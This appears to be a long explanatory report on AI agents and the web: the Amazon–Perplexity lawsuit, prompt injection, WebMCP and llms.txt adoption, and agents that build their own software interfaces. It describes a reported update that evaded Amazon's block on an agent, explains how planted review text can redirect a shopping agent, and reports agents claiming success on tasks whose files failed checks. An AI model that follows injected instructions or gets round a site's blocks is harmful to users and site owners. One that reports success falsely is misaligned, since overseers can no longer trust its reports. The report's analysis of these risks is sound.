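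PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's claim that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released an update designed to evade it within 24 hours. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed how the Assistant identified itself. In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop "disguising Comet as a Google Chrome browser" and respect Amazon's decisions about agents. Amazon sued four days later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025).

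Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and on a similar Californian law. Under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

On 9 March 2026, the district court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case went on, though the judge had earlier indicated that it was a close call. The court found that a customer's permission to use an account did not give Perplexity permission from Amazon, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains. The ban never took full effect because the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals paused it about a week later, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026)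 reports. The appeals court lifted the ban on 4 August.

The deciding question in the appeal was who had accessed Amazon. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at checkout. Amazon replied that Safari only displays pages, whereas the Assistant acts autonomously under directions from Perplexity's servers. Smith concluded that the customer had accessed Amazon, using the Assistant as a tool. Perplexity received screenshots and sent back instructions, but its servers did not communicate directly with Amazon's. Smith added that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary customers to criminal liability for helping Perplexity.

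Smith also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not pick the best price, delivery method or product, but Smith considered this harm too abstract to justify a ban. Amazon's security expert described several risks, but only one involved a shopping website, and that site was not Amazon.

The decision concerned only the meaning of "access" in two laws, on the evidence then before the court. Smith left open whether, on other facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant enough to count as entering Amazon's servers. He also noted that Amazon could still regulate access through the terms its customers accept.

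Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then turned to contract law in an amended complaint filed on 21 September, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). It also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that the company's own servers contradicted. The dispute was still open in late September, when Perplexity had a favourable ruling on hacking law but faced new claims.

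By then Amazon was also using its terms against Meta, a much larger company. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported that Amazon had blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent, after asking Meta to remove Amazon from the service. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised AI agent was breaking conditions the customers had accepted.

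Amazon objected that Muse, Meta's shopping agent, did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' log-in details, though Meta had already said that Muse cannot see passwords. Amazon also complained that agents bypass its personalised recommendations, which suggests that it was protecting how it sells as well as its customers' security. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI.

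In November 2025, Amazon barred the OpenAI program that fetches live pages when a ChatGPT user asks for them, according to Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025). Scot Wingo, who runs a company that advises retailers on AI shopping, told Modern Retail that Amazon "doesn't want to just be the back end of the internet". Amazon launched its own agents in 2025, so it has a commercial reason to keep rivals from coming between it and its customers.

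Amazon went to court because Comet could already shop in its store, though not always well. None of these complaints was that agents could not use the store. As agents get past the obstacles that designers created by accident, site owners have more reason to block them deliberately.

The case also suggests that a web designed for people can help agents as well as hinder them. Perplexity won its appeal partly because the Assistant worked through a browser on the customer's computer, using the same pages as the customer. If the Assistant had needed an API key, Amazon could have refused to provide one without going to court. An agent that contacts the shop from its developer's servers might not get the same protection, since Smith's reasoning depended on how Comet was built.

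### Text that an agent mistakes for an instruction

A language model receives its user's request and the contents of a web page as parts of the same input. Developers train it to follow the request and treat the page as information, but the model can confuse the two. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by writing text that an agent may take as an instruction. A product review might contain an instruction for AI assistants to buy a different brand, or to post the customer's address in a reply. A person would see only a strange review, but an agent that followed the instruction would act through the customer's account, possibly with the customer's card.

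Anyone who can post a review, a comment or an advertisement can attempt the attack without the shop owner's involvement. Attackers can also easily try many times. If a model ignored 99 out of 100 attackers' instructions and each attempt were independent, it would still have about a 63 per cent chance of following at least one out of 100.

Users and developers therefore limit what an agent may do even on sites that allow agents. They may require approval before a payment, keep the agent out of email and bank accounts, or let it read pages but not post to them. Constantin reports Meta's claim that Muse can use log-in details from secure storage without seeing them. If so, hostile text could not make the model reveal a password, although it might still get the agent to misuse an account it was already logged in to.

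These limits make agents less useful. A shopper who has to approve every page saves little time, and an agent without access to email can't find the receipt for a return. Better page design can help a little, for example by marking which text came from customers, but the agent would still have to interpret that text correctly.

### What a more capable model would change

Most design barriers should keep shrinking as models improve. A model with good vision can recognise a basket icon that has no name, read a photographed menu and notice that a price has changed since its last screenshot. Developers can add the missing support for cookies and JavaScript to their own harnesses without a better model or website.

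Models may also become much harder to fool with hostile text. That would weaken the case for restricting them, but each user would still have to decide when to trust an agent with a bank account. Banks will keep requiring the account holder to complete identity checks as long as they want proof that a person has agreed.

CAPTCHAs, bot detection and contractual bans reflect what a site's owner allows, however capable the model is. In the invented errand with three chances, the site usually let the agent in, and the agent's decisions were the bottleneck. If Amazon's block on Muse works, Muse has almost no chance of getting in, and neither clearer buttons nor perfect judgement would help it succeed there.

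How much access limits agents overall depends on how many tasks take them to websites whose owners refuse them, and counts of bot traffic do not measure this. It also depends on whether the user can use another site. A shopper can buy shoes from another store, but someone returning a pair bought on Amazon has to deal with Amazon.

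## Will website owners build separate interfaces for agents?

An owner who wants agents as customers can stop blocking them and can also build ways to serve them directly. Since late 2024, AI companies, browser makers and researchers have proposed ways to do this. A site can offer functions for agents to call, describe its content in plain text, check who sent an agent, or charge the agent. Most of these take time or money to set up and benefit the owner only if agents later use them.

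### A table for four, booked twice

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a table for four at 7 pm on Friday 11 December. *WebMCP* (Menon, 2026) describes how an agent does this on an ordinary restaurant page. The agent reads the page's code, works out which of about forty generic elements is the date picker, guesses that the green button means "confirm", clicks it, waits, and reads the page again to see whether anything happened.

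In Menon's alternative, the restaurant's developer adds a function called `book_table` to the page. The agent then needs to send only one request:

`book_table(date: "2026-12-11", time: "19:00", party_size: 4)`

The restaurant's own code makes the booking and returns a confirmation or an error. The two routes give the agent different information.

| What the agent needs to know | Ordinary page | Declared function |
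|---|---|---|
| Whether the site takes bookings | A link or button it has to find | The function's name and description |
| Which details to supply | Fields and labels, perhaps on several screens | A list of required inputs |
| How to enter the date | Whatever the date picker accepts | A stated format |
| Whether 7 pm is free | Times that are greyed out or missing | Nothing, until the booking succeeds or fails |
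| Whether the booking worked | A changed page to interpret | A returned message |
| Deposits, terrace seats, high chairs | Any text or picture on the page | Only what the developer included |

The function offers less information than the page, but in a form that is easier to use. A developer can fill some of the gaps with more functions. In a similar booking demo, Google Chrome Labs' *WebMCP* replaces more than 40 page elements with three functions, including one that lists the free times in a range of dates. An agent can also call the function to book and read the page to find out about the terrace.

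### Where the function runs

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic created, a website owner runs a separate program called an MCP server. The server sends each connected agent a list of functions, with a plain-language description of each and the inputs it takes. The agent's model chooses a function, the harness sends the request, and the server returns a result. Jesus and Morrison explain in *Introducing the Agent Readiness score. Is your site agent-ready?* that MCP appeals to owners because they can write one server that works with every compatible agent, instead of a connection for each AI product.

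But an MCP server has no access to the page that the customer has open, so the developer has to reproduce the customer's login and current state, such as a half-filled basket, on the server. WebMCP avoids this by putting the functions in the page. The page's code registers them with the browser, and an agent in the browser can call them while the customer is logged in and watching. Google (2026) offers a simpler version for ordinary forms, in which the developer only annotates the existing HTML.

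*Imperative API* (Klepper and Beaufort, 2026) describes labels that a developer can attach to each function. One marks functions that only read information. Another marks actions with serious or irreversible results, such as booking a flight, so that the browser can require the user's approval. A third marks functions whose output may include text from strangers, such as customer reviews, which could contain a prompt injection. The site's developer chooses the labels, so they offer little protection against a dishonest site.

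Google Chrome Labs presents WebMCP as more secure than reading pages. However, OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* warns that a function may do things the visible page cannot, which creates new risks of prompt injection and stolen data. ChatGPT therefore checks each function, and the information it would receive, before every call.

WebMCP gives little help to an agent that is still choosing a restaurant. According to Google, an agent has to visit a site to learn whether it offers any functions, so an agent comparing twenty restaurants would still have to open twenty pages. Google also designed WebMCP mainly for use in a browser with a person present. It warns that developers of complex sites may have to rewrite some of their code.

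### VOIX's speed test

*Building the Web for Agents* (Schultze, Schoenfeld and colleagues, 2025) presents and tests a similar framework called VOIX, which adds two elements to a page's HTML. A `<tool>` element declares an action, and a `<context>` element describes the current state the agent should know about, such as the tasks already on a to-do list. A browser extension passes both to a model of the user's choice, which receives only what the developer has exposed. The website never receives the user's conversation.

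Sixteen people, some with little or no experience of web development, used VOIX to build six applications in three days. They rated its usability at 72.3 out of 100 on a standard questionnaire on which the average score is 68. The researchers then timed 11 tasks on three of the applications. They compared VOIX with Perplexity's Comet and with an agent in the BrowserGym research harness, both of which had to use the ordinary pages. The table gives the times in seconds for five of the tasks.

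| Task | VOIX | Comet | BrowserGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export a drawing as an image | 1.30 | 10.12 | 4.25 |
| Rotate a green triangle | 1.11 | 89.12 | Failed |
| Create a task on a project board | 1.62 | 26.14 | 33.01 |
| Start the first day of a workout plan | 1.07 | Failed | 26.27 |
| Plan a week of workouts | 14.38 | 229.52 | 1,271.00 |

VOIX completed all 11 tasks in a median time of 1.3 seconds. Comet completed 10 and took 3 to 80 times as long as VOIX on those tasks. The BrowserGym agent completed 9 and took 3 to 88 times as long.

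These ratios are rough, because the three systems used different models and each timing comes from a single run. The test also favoured VOIX, since the developers had already declared functions that fitted the tasks. It shows how fast an agent can be when a developer has foreseen the request, but not how often that would happen with real users.

Schultze and colleagues recognise this problem. A function for each click is easy to maintain but saves little time, while a function for a whole job saves more time but is useless to someone who wants something slightly different. Some of the teams were unsure which functions would be worth having, so they settled for simple ones that create and delete records. The researchers also warn that the functions can stop matching the visible page, for example if a developer adds a button and forgets to declare a function for it.

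### Reading, identity and payment

Often an agent only needs to read a site. Jeremy Howard proposed llms.txt for this purpose in September 2024. This text file contains a short summary of the site and an annotated list of its most important pages. A site can also send agents a plain-text copy of each page. Jesus and Morrison, who work at Cloudflare, found that this cut the number of tokens by up to 80 per cent. In their test, an agent answering technical questions used 31 per cent fewer tokens and found the right answer 66 per cent faster with Cloudflare's reorganised documentation than it did on average with other companies' documentation.

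Website owners who want to admit only some agents need a way to tell them apart. Under a draft standard called Web Bot Auth, an agent signs its requests with a secret key, and the site checks the signature against a public key that the agent's operator has published. This prevents other programs from impersonating the agent. Galilee and colleagues describe a companion scheme called PACT, in which a site that has a history with a customer, such as past purchases, issues anonymous tokens. The customer's agent can show these to other sites as evidence that it is acting for a real person.

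Neither scheme requires a site to let the agent in, so Perplexity would still have the same reason not to identify its Assistant to Amazon.

The x402 standard handles payment with "402 Payment Required", a status code that has existed since 1997 but that sites have hardly used. When an agent requests a page, the site replies with this code and a price in a form the agent can read. The agent pays and requests the page again. Two other standards, the Universal Commerce Protocol and the Agentic Commerce Protocol, cover finding and buying products.

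Bandara and colleagues oppose charging agents for every request. They think an agent should pay what its user would have paid, and that paid subscriptions should cover a number of tokens instead of page views.

### Adoption by late 2026

Large companies support WebMCP, but it is not yet a finished standard. Engineers from Microsoft and Google edit the draft, and the Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* states that the draft is not on the Standards Track of the W3C, the web's main standards body. Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* (2026) planned a trial in Chrome versions 149 to 156, in which sites could register to turn on the unfinished feature for their visitors, and a general release in version 157. As of 26 November, Klepper and Beaufort's guide covered features for versions 159 and 160 but still linked to the trial and warned that WebMCP might change.

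Other browsers lag behind Chrome. Microsoft's *WebMCP* lists a trial for the Edge browser that was due to expire on 17 November. As of May, Chromium had recorded no stated position from the makers of the Firefox and Safari engines, and MCP Playground reported in late August that neither browser's maker had committed to WebMCP.

In March 2025, OpenAI adopted MCP, which its rival Anthropic had created, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic’s MCP LLM connectivity protocol* (2025). ChatGPT's desktop app can now call WebMCP functions in its built-in browser, and it may return to ordinary browsing on sites that have none. In May 2026, Google promised that Gemini in Chrome would soon support WebMCP too.

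Shopify, which runs online stores for other businesses, took the largest step by a seller. In August 2026, it added the same WebMCP functions to every store that uses its standard template system, without merchants having to do anything. According to Shopify's *WebMCP support for Liquid and Hydrogen storefronts*, agents can search the catalogue, change the basket and go to checkout. *Shopify Stores are Getting WebMCP*, a blog post by the start-up nekuda, reports that some of the functions broke on certain pages.

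Amazon, by contrast, blocks other companies' shopping agents. It may still want to influence the rules, since the marketing company Digital Applied (2026) lists Amazon as a backer of the Universal Commerce Protocol.

Estimates of how many sites have adopted these standards vary with the sample. Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive, requested llms.txt from a large random sample of the sites it could reach for *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026). Ahrefs' *We Analyzed 137K Sites* covers a different set of domains, and Rankability's *llms.txt Adoption Research Report* (2026) covers the most popular ones. Jesus and Morrison scanned the 200,000 most visited domains in April, excluding types that agents would hardly use, such as advertising servers.

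| What the researchers looked for | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| llms.txt | Random sample of reachable sites, July 2026 | 11.7% |
| llms.txt | 137,000 domains, May 2026 | 28% |
| llms.txt or its longer version | 1,000 most popular domains, September 2026 | At least 9.3%; 47.4% unknown |
| Plain-text copies of pages on request | Most visited domains, April 2026 | 3.9% |
| Draft files announcing an MCP server or a site's APIs | Most visited domains, April 2026 | Fewer than 15 sites |

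The last figure probably understates MCP use, because a site can run an MCP server without publishing the draft file that announces it. Common Crawl found that 45 per cent of the llms.txt files it collected mentioned MCP. Nearly all of those files came from the website builder Wix, which adds a line directing agents to an MCP address.

Wix produced 41 per cent of the files, and about two-thirds came from templates. Most owners therefore probably never decided to build anything for agents. A supplier did it for them, as Shopify did for its merchants.

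### What owners gain and lose

A restaurant earns money from diners, so a booking made by an agent is worth about as much to it as one made by a person. If agents give up on its booking page, the restaurant loses customers. A separate interface for agents may also reduce the cost of running its website, since one function call can replace several pages of photographs and scripts.

A recipe site that depends on advertising is in a different position, because agents don't look at advertisements. Galilee and colleagues suggest that such a site could charge agents a fraction of a cent per page fetch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that advertisers pay the site $10 per thousand human visits, or one cent per visit. At 0.2 cents per fetch, the site would need five paid fetches to replace each lost human visit. If an AI company kept a copy of the recipe and used it to answer a thousand people, the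 site would earn 0.2 cents instead of $10. Charging per fetch might work for pages that change often, such as news or stock levels, but it works badly for a recipe that stays the same for years.

A shop that builds an interface for agents still sells its products directly but loses some control over how customers choose. On its own pages, it can put a profitable brand first or suggest a warranty at checkout. An agent that calls the search functions of five shops may compare only price and delivery time. The shop also learns less about its customers. When a person browses, the shop can record which products they looked at and where they hesitated, but an agent may send only the final order. VOIX's privacy protection also limits what the shop learns, because it hides the user's conversation from the site.

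WebMCP's designers have tried to reduce this problem. The functions run in the visible page, which Google tells owners preserves their branding and design. At Shopify, a basket that slides open when a person adds a product also opens when an agent does. MCP Apps, a related standard, lets a service send part of its own interface for the agent to display. Salkever (2026), in *The Web Is Growing a Second Interface*, expects agents to do the mechanical work and people to make the choices where it helps to see the options. Customers would then still see the shop's branding, unless they leave the agent to finish alone.

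### Why each side waits

A declared function is useless if no agent calls it, and an agent's developer gains little by supporting functions that few sites offer. The web company Liip added WebMCP to its chatbot software, then waited six months for ChatGPT to support it. Site owners have also had good reason to wait because the WebMCP draft keeps changing. *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* (Nabors, 2026) lists several commands that the editors removed or replaced during 2026, changes that forced early adopters to rewrite working code.

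Most website owners who published llms.txt files did so before agents were using them. Ahrefs found that 97 per cent of the files in its sample received no requests in May 2026. According to Search Engine Journal, Google's John Mueller called llms.txt a "temporary crutch" that might save AI coding tools some tokens. Cloudflare also found that only three of the seven agents it tested in February 2026 requested plain-text pages by default.

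Software documentation is an exception, because programmers already use agents to read it. Salkever reports that AI bots made 11.6 per cent of more than 10 million requests to the documentation of the payments company Adyen, and that most of the generative-AI traffic came from assistants helping developers with coding. Adyen responded by providing an llms.txt file and plain-text pages. Companies like Adyen also have a clear reason to help agents, since a developer whose agent can follow the documentation is more likely to use the product.

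Another reason for owners to hesitate is that they pay to build and maintain the interface, while the agent's user or developer keeps most of the money it saves. In the earlier comparisons of screens with code, using code lowered costs more consistently than it raised success rates. Unless agents complete more purchases or prefer sites that are cheap to use, the owner may get little in return.

A company that controls many sites, or both sides of the exchange between sites and agents, can act without waiting for others to go first. Shopify made its functions available to agents on all its stores at once. Google makes both a browser and an agent. OpenAI ran a contest for developers who built WebMCP applications, with judges from Google, Cloudflare and Shopify.

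### The Semantic Web

People have tried before to add a layer for machines to the web. In 2001, the web's inventor, Tim Berners-Lee, wrote *The Semantic Web* in *Scientific American* with James Hendler and Ora Lassila. The article begins with a brother and sister whose mother needs physiotherapy. The sister's software agent gets the prescription from the doctor's agent, looks for well-rated clinics that are near the mother's home and covered by her insurance, and matches free appointments with the family's calendars.

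They expected software to rely on statements added by site owners, rather than read ordinary pages as a person would. These statements would use a common format called RDF, each linking a subject to a value through a property, such as "this clinic – accepts – this insurance". Shared vocabularies called ontologies would define the terms and give rules for drawing conclusions. If one site wrote "postcode" and another "zip code", the agent could use an ontology to recognize that the two meant the same.

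Parts of this plan succeeded. Libraries and medical researchers use RDF and ontologies to combine databases. In 2011, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo launched schema.org, a simpler shared vocabulary for things like products, recipes and events. Guha, Brickley and Macbeth found schema.org markup on 31 per cent of pages in a sample of 10 billion (*Schema.org*, 2016). Site owners had a reason to add the markup, because search engines could then show a recipe's cooking time or a product's price in their results.

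The general-purpose agents did not follow. Detailed markup took expert work, and owners who added it early had almost no agents to serve. Competing groups also described the same things in different ways. Cory Doctorow argued in his essay *Metacrap* (2001) that people are too lazy, careless and dishonest to describe their own pages reliably. Search engines rewarded only a small part of the plan with better listings, and most commercial sites adopted that part.

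Some llms.txt files support Doctorow's view. In Common Crawl's collection, 23 per cent of the files contained no links, although the format is mainly for listing links, and 2.5 per cent only advertised a domain name for sale. The file at proform.com listed Common Crawl's crawler as blocked, while the site's robots.txt allowed it.

A restaurant owner is more likely to notice a broken booking function than an error in a description that nobody reads. The broken function loses the restaurant bookings, so the owner has a reason to test and repair it. This applies only if enough agents call the function for the losses to matter.

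### What has changed since 2001

Today's agents don't need a shared ontology, because a language model can usually tell that `party_size` on one restaurant's page means the same as `guests` on another's. The developer still has to describe each input clearly, but can do so in ordinary language.

Agents can also already use ordinary pages, so agents have customers before any website owner adopts a new standard. A restaurant can declare a single booking function and let agents use the page for everything else. In 2001, software could not have arranged the physiotherapy until the doctor, the insurer and the clinics had all added markup. Owners can therefore start small more easily now, but they also have less reason to start because agents can use their existing pages.

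Writing the interface has also become easier. Cloudflare's scanner gives owners prompts they can give to a coding agent, one for each standard their site lacks. Someone still has to decide which functions to offer and check that they are safe. The Chromium team also warns that developers may have to duplicate code that already runs the visible page.

Whether an interface pays for itself depends on how quickly these changes happen. In an invented example, agents visit a shop 10,000 times a year and each extra completed order brings it $10 in profit. The yearly gain is the number of visits multiplied by the share of agents that call functions, the rise in the completion rate and the profit per order.

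| Situation | Agents that call functions | Rise in completed orders | Yearly gain | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People write the interface | 20% | 5 points | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| A coding agent writes it | 20% | 5 points | $1,000 | $500 |
| Agents also get better at ordinary pages | 20% | 1 point | $200 | $500 |
| All agents also call functions | 100% | 1 point | $1,000 | $500 |

In this example, cheaper programming makes the interface profitable. Better agents then make it unprofitable again, until more of them support it. A merchant on Shopify doesn't need to do this calculation, because Shopify pays for the interface. In effect, Amazon doesn't need to either if it expects to lose money when another company's agent visits, because a cheaper interface wouldn't make it want those visits.

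## Can agents make the interfaces they need?

A coding agent that can write an interface for a shop's owner can also write one for itself. Agents already do this in a small way. Lu and colleagues let GPT-5.6 Sol save the programs it wrote while working on OSWorld 2.0, the set of long computer tasks, and it saved at least one program in 84.8 per cent of the tasks. One task required finding a user's 2024 medical records among the files on a desktop. The agent wrote a program that combined the image files into a single picture, then read them all at once instead of opening them one by one. Across the benchmark it saved 776 programs and ran about a quarter of them more than once.

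If agents can reliably make the interfaces they need, it matters less that website owners are slow to help them. The benefit depends on how much a better interface helps the same agent.

### The same agent on newer software

Wu and colleagues measured this by comparing old and new releases of six desktop programs on 255 tasks. The agents wrote code that called each program's SDK, the set of functions it provides for outside programmers, instead of using the screen, so the experiment compares interfaces made for human developers. Each agent had three tries at a task and needed to succeed once.

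The newest release beat the oldest in all 12 combinations of model and program. The largest gains came on QGIS, a program for making and analysing maps, where Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 33 to 65 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 41 to 69. On the slide editor Impress, Haiku rose from 33 to 52 per cent.

One QGIS task is to make a map that shades countries by GDP, in bands of equal width. In release 3.10, the agent had to work out eleven bands itself and assemble them through a long series of poorly documented calls. It failed after 33 turns and 662,000 input tokens. Release 3.44 has a function that creates all the bands from a given width. The same agent finished in 11 turns with 36,000 tokens.

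Wu and colleagues credit three properties of an interface:

- **Discoverability** is how easily an agent can find a function and learn how to call it. The average description of a QGIS function grew by 20 per cent between the two releases.
- **Granularity** is how closely a function matches something a user wants done, such as creating the bands. QGIS's toolbox of ready-made operations grew from 272 to 440.
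- **Observability** is whether an agent can read back what it has changed. This stayed limited in every release. Even the newest QGIS has a function that sets the angle of a fill symbol but no matching function that reports it.

The experiment shows that newer releases helped, but it shows less clearly why. On QGIS tasks that Haiku solved in every release, it made 30 per cent fewer calls in the newest release but spent as many turns exploring. DeepSeek explored 31 per cent less but made slightly more calls. The models' training data may also have contained more example code for some releases than for others.

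On QGIS, the newer release helped more than a better model did. It raised Haiku's score by 32 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 13 points higher than Haiku on the newest release. On Impress, the better model added 25 points and the newer release 19. Wu and colleagues did not run Opus on the old releases, where its lead might have been different, but the interface was probably the bottleneck for Haiku on the old QGIS.

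QGIS's developers made these improvements for people, but agents benefited too. The old interface may have held agents back more because it was clumsy for everyone than because it was designed for humans.

### Building commands from an installed program

Wu and colleagues then tried to get similar improvements without waiting for a new release. In their system, ANIS, a coding agent examines a program while it is running. It collects possible operations from the program's registry, its menus and the objects that code can create. ANIS runs each operation, saves the file, reopens it, and keeps the operation only if its effect is still there.

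Each operation that passes becomes a command with a description of its inputs and an example. Where the program allows it, ANIS adds a second command that reads the result back. It groups commands by the object they act on, so an agent working on a map layout does not have to read through thousands of other commands.

ANIS also builds larger commands from records of what agents do. When the same sequence of commands occurs in at least three requests, a model checks whether it serves a shared goal. If it does, ANIS packages the sequence as one command and tests it on a clean file. In QGIS, one such command creates a printable page and adds the map, legend, scale bar and title, a task that had taken five steps.

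The researchers tested the result on 368 tasks in eight programs, all at their newest release.

| Model | SDK | Small commands | Small and larger commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61.4% | 64.9% | 67.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 68.5% | 72.3% | 74.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70.9% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.4% | Not tested | Not tested |

Both tested models also used about three-quarters fewer tokens per task. How much the larger commands helped is less certain, because ANIS built them from agents' work on the same tasks. On 110 tasks that the researchers set aside for testing, agents completed 67 with the larger commands and 64 without them, a difference that could easily be chance.

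Being able to read results back mattered more. When the researchers told DeepSeek not to use the reading commands, its success rate fell from 72.3 to 60.3 per cent. In one task in the 3D program Blender, the agent had to turn a chair to face a table. Without reading the chair's starting position, it rotated the chair 180 degrees and received a message that the command had succeeded, but the chair still faced the wrong way.

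The generated commands performed worse than the SDK in two programs. In FreeCAD, DeepSeek's success rate fell from 96.8 to 77.4 per cent. Many FreeCAD operations work only when the right sketches and earlier modelling steps are in place. ANIS had not set up those conditions for some operations, so its automatic tests rejected them.

Other ways of generating commands can do much worse. *CLI-Anything* (Yang, Fan and Huang, 2026) presents another system for turning programs into command-line tools, but DeepSeek completed only 17.4 per cent of the same tasks with the tools this system generated. Wu and colleagues attribute 98.7 per cent of the failures to missing commands, which also limited command-line agents in the study of 440 desktop tasks.

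### A strong builder and weak users

Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model than Haiku or DeepSeek, built these interfaces for them, taking 17 to 36 hours per program. Even with all the generated commands, neither small model matched Opus 4.6's results with the ordinary SDK.

*The Tool Illusion* (2026), a study of web agents, reports that tools made by a model mainly help models clearly weaker than the maker. For stronger models, the benefit was limited, inconsistent or negative. This fits the finding by Shi and colleagues that added commands let GPT-5.5 complete only three more of 244 tasks. ANIS may therefore be most useful for having an expensive model explore once so that cheap models can do the daily work. No one has tested whether Opus 4.8 would complete more tasks with its own commands.

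### Reading the file instead of the screen

In *StateAct*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) use a stronger model and don't build a set of commands first. Their harness directs the agent to a program's state, meaning the files, databases and page code that hold its data. Different states can look the same on screen. A spreadsheet cell that shows 1,240 may contain a formula or a typed number, and no improvement in vision could tell them apart from the screen image alone. An agent can click the cell to find out, but one line of code reads its contents exactly.

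The main agent finds where each program keeps its data and changes it with code. It passes visual jobs to a second agent that uses the screen, as it did in 28 of the 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0. When the main agent considers the work finished, a third agent that has seen only the user's instruction inspects the saved result. In one case, the third agent found that only 8 of 14 calendar events had been saved and sent the work back.

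With Claude Opus 4.8 as the main model, binary completion rose from 20.6 to 26.9 per cent, or about seven more tasks. The partial score rose from 54.8 to 61.6 per cent, and the cost per task fell from about $72 to $7.80. On the shorter tasks of the original OSWorld, binary completion rose only from 77.3 to 78.4 per cent.

Access to program state cannot explain the whole gain, because the harness changed in several ways at once. An agent with only a command line had a partial score of 45.9 per cent, lower than the original screenshot agent's. Without its written plan and its method of condensing old context, StateAct completed 21.3 per cent of tasks, barely more than the original agent.

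Even with better access, the agent fell short of full marks on 79 tasks. Yang, Jian and colleagues traced 38 of these shortfalls mainly to faulty reasoning, such as a wrong value or a misread instruction. They conclude that the agent's reasoning, rather than what it can see, is now the bottleneck on long tasks.

### Letting the model choose

Wang and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, gave agents code, the accessibility tree and the screen, and let the model choose among them. Their system, Hybrid Computer Use, can carry out several actions in one call and report what changed. Before each action, it checks that the target is still there, since a dialog opened through one interface can cover a button the agent saw through another.

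The routes complement each other. In one task in the image editor GIMP, the agent typed "Square" into a field, but the accessibility tree did not show the new value, so the agent took a screenshot to confirm the change. It then pressed OK through the tree.

On the original OSWorld, removing the accessibility tree lowered GPT-5.4's score from 65.6 to 62.8 per cent. Removing the screen left the score about the same but increased the number of steps by 12 per cent. GPT-5.4 made 80 per cent of its desktop calls through the accessibility tree, while Claude Opus 5.5 made 94 per cent through the screen.

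The table shows both systems' results on OSWorld 2.0. StateAct ran on an earlier release of the benchmark, so its rows can be compared only with each other.

| Model | Interface | Partial score | Binary completion | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Original harness | 54.8% | 20.6% | About $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | StateAct | 61.6% | 26.9% | About $7.80 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Official leaderboard run | 68.3% | 31.4% | $28.43 |
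| Claude Opus 5 | Hybrid Computer Use | 72.1% | 35.2% | $22.67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | CUA Driver | 68.8% | 31.5% | $10.05 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Hybrid Computer Use | 72.4% | 32.4% | $10.03 |

The two GPT-6 Astra runs are the fairest comparison, because they used the same harness. CUA Driver, an open-source interface, also offers all three routes, so the comparison measures how well each system combines them. Astra's partial score rose by 3.6 points, but it fully completed only one more task. The same model averaged 75.0 per cent with screenshots in Aggarwal and colleagues' tests, at a lower cost. Their set-up differed, but the result gives little reason to think that the screen is what stops Astra from finishing long jobs.

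### Commands that report success

An agent that makes its own tools also has to check that they work. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that a growing collection of unvalidated tools can make an agent more brittle. Yang, Fan and Huang describe programs that exit without an error but produce no usable file. If an agent sees only the file's name and a message that the export succeeded, it can miss a blank page that a person would notice.

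ANIS catches this kind of fault by reopening the saved file, and StateAct's inspecting agent catches missing or misplaced results. Both are worse at catching results that are complete but wrong. StateAct's inspecting agent passed 68 of the 76 flawed results that reached it. It usually read the same sources as the main agent and misunderstood them in the same way. Wu and colleagues likewise found 581 runs in which an agent reported success but the file failed the check. In 416 of these, the agent had read the file back.

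*Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026) describes a stricter method for handling industrial alarms. A model builds a tool for each step of the written procedure and tests it on past cases with known answers. If a tool later fails, the agent writes new code instead. This suits a factory that handles the same alarms every day, but someone has to supply the correct answers, and a person with one unusual expense claim has none.

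### Closed programs

The eight programs in Wu and colleagues' study are all open source, and each has an SDK that an agent can explore. Many commercial programs offer much less. *APISENSOR* (2026) notes that source code and interface specifications are usually unavailable for closed systems, so an outsider has to infer their functions from network traffic.

Yang, Fan and Huang built an interface for the card game Slay the Spire II, which has none for outside programs. Their interface includes a module that runs inside the game and reads the player's cards, energy and opponents directly. It reduces the game to 15 kinds of decision and 24 actions, such as playing a card or choosing a route. Some actions exist only as buttons, so the module presses those from inside the game.

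This works because a player can install modifications to the game. An employee usually can't add a module to the company's payroll program, and Yang, Fan and Huang accept that agents will still have to use the screen for some software. *ClawGUI* (2026), a system for phone agents, likewise uses commands where an app supports them and the touchscreen elsewhere.

### Other people's servers

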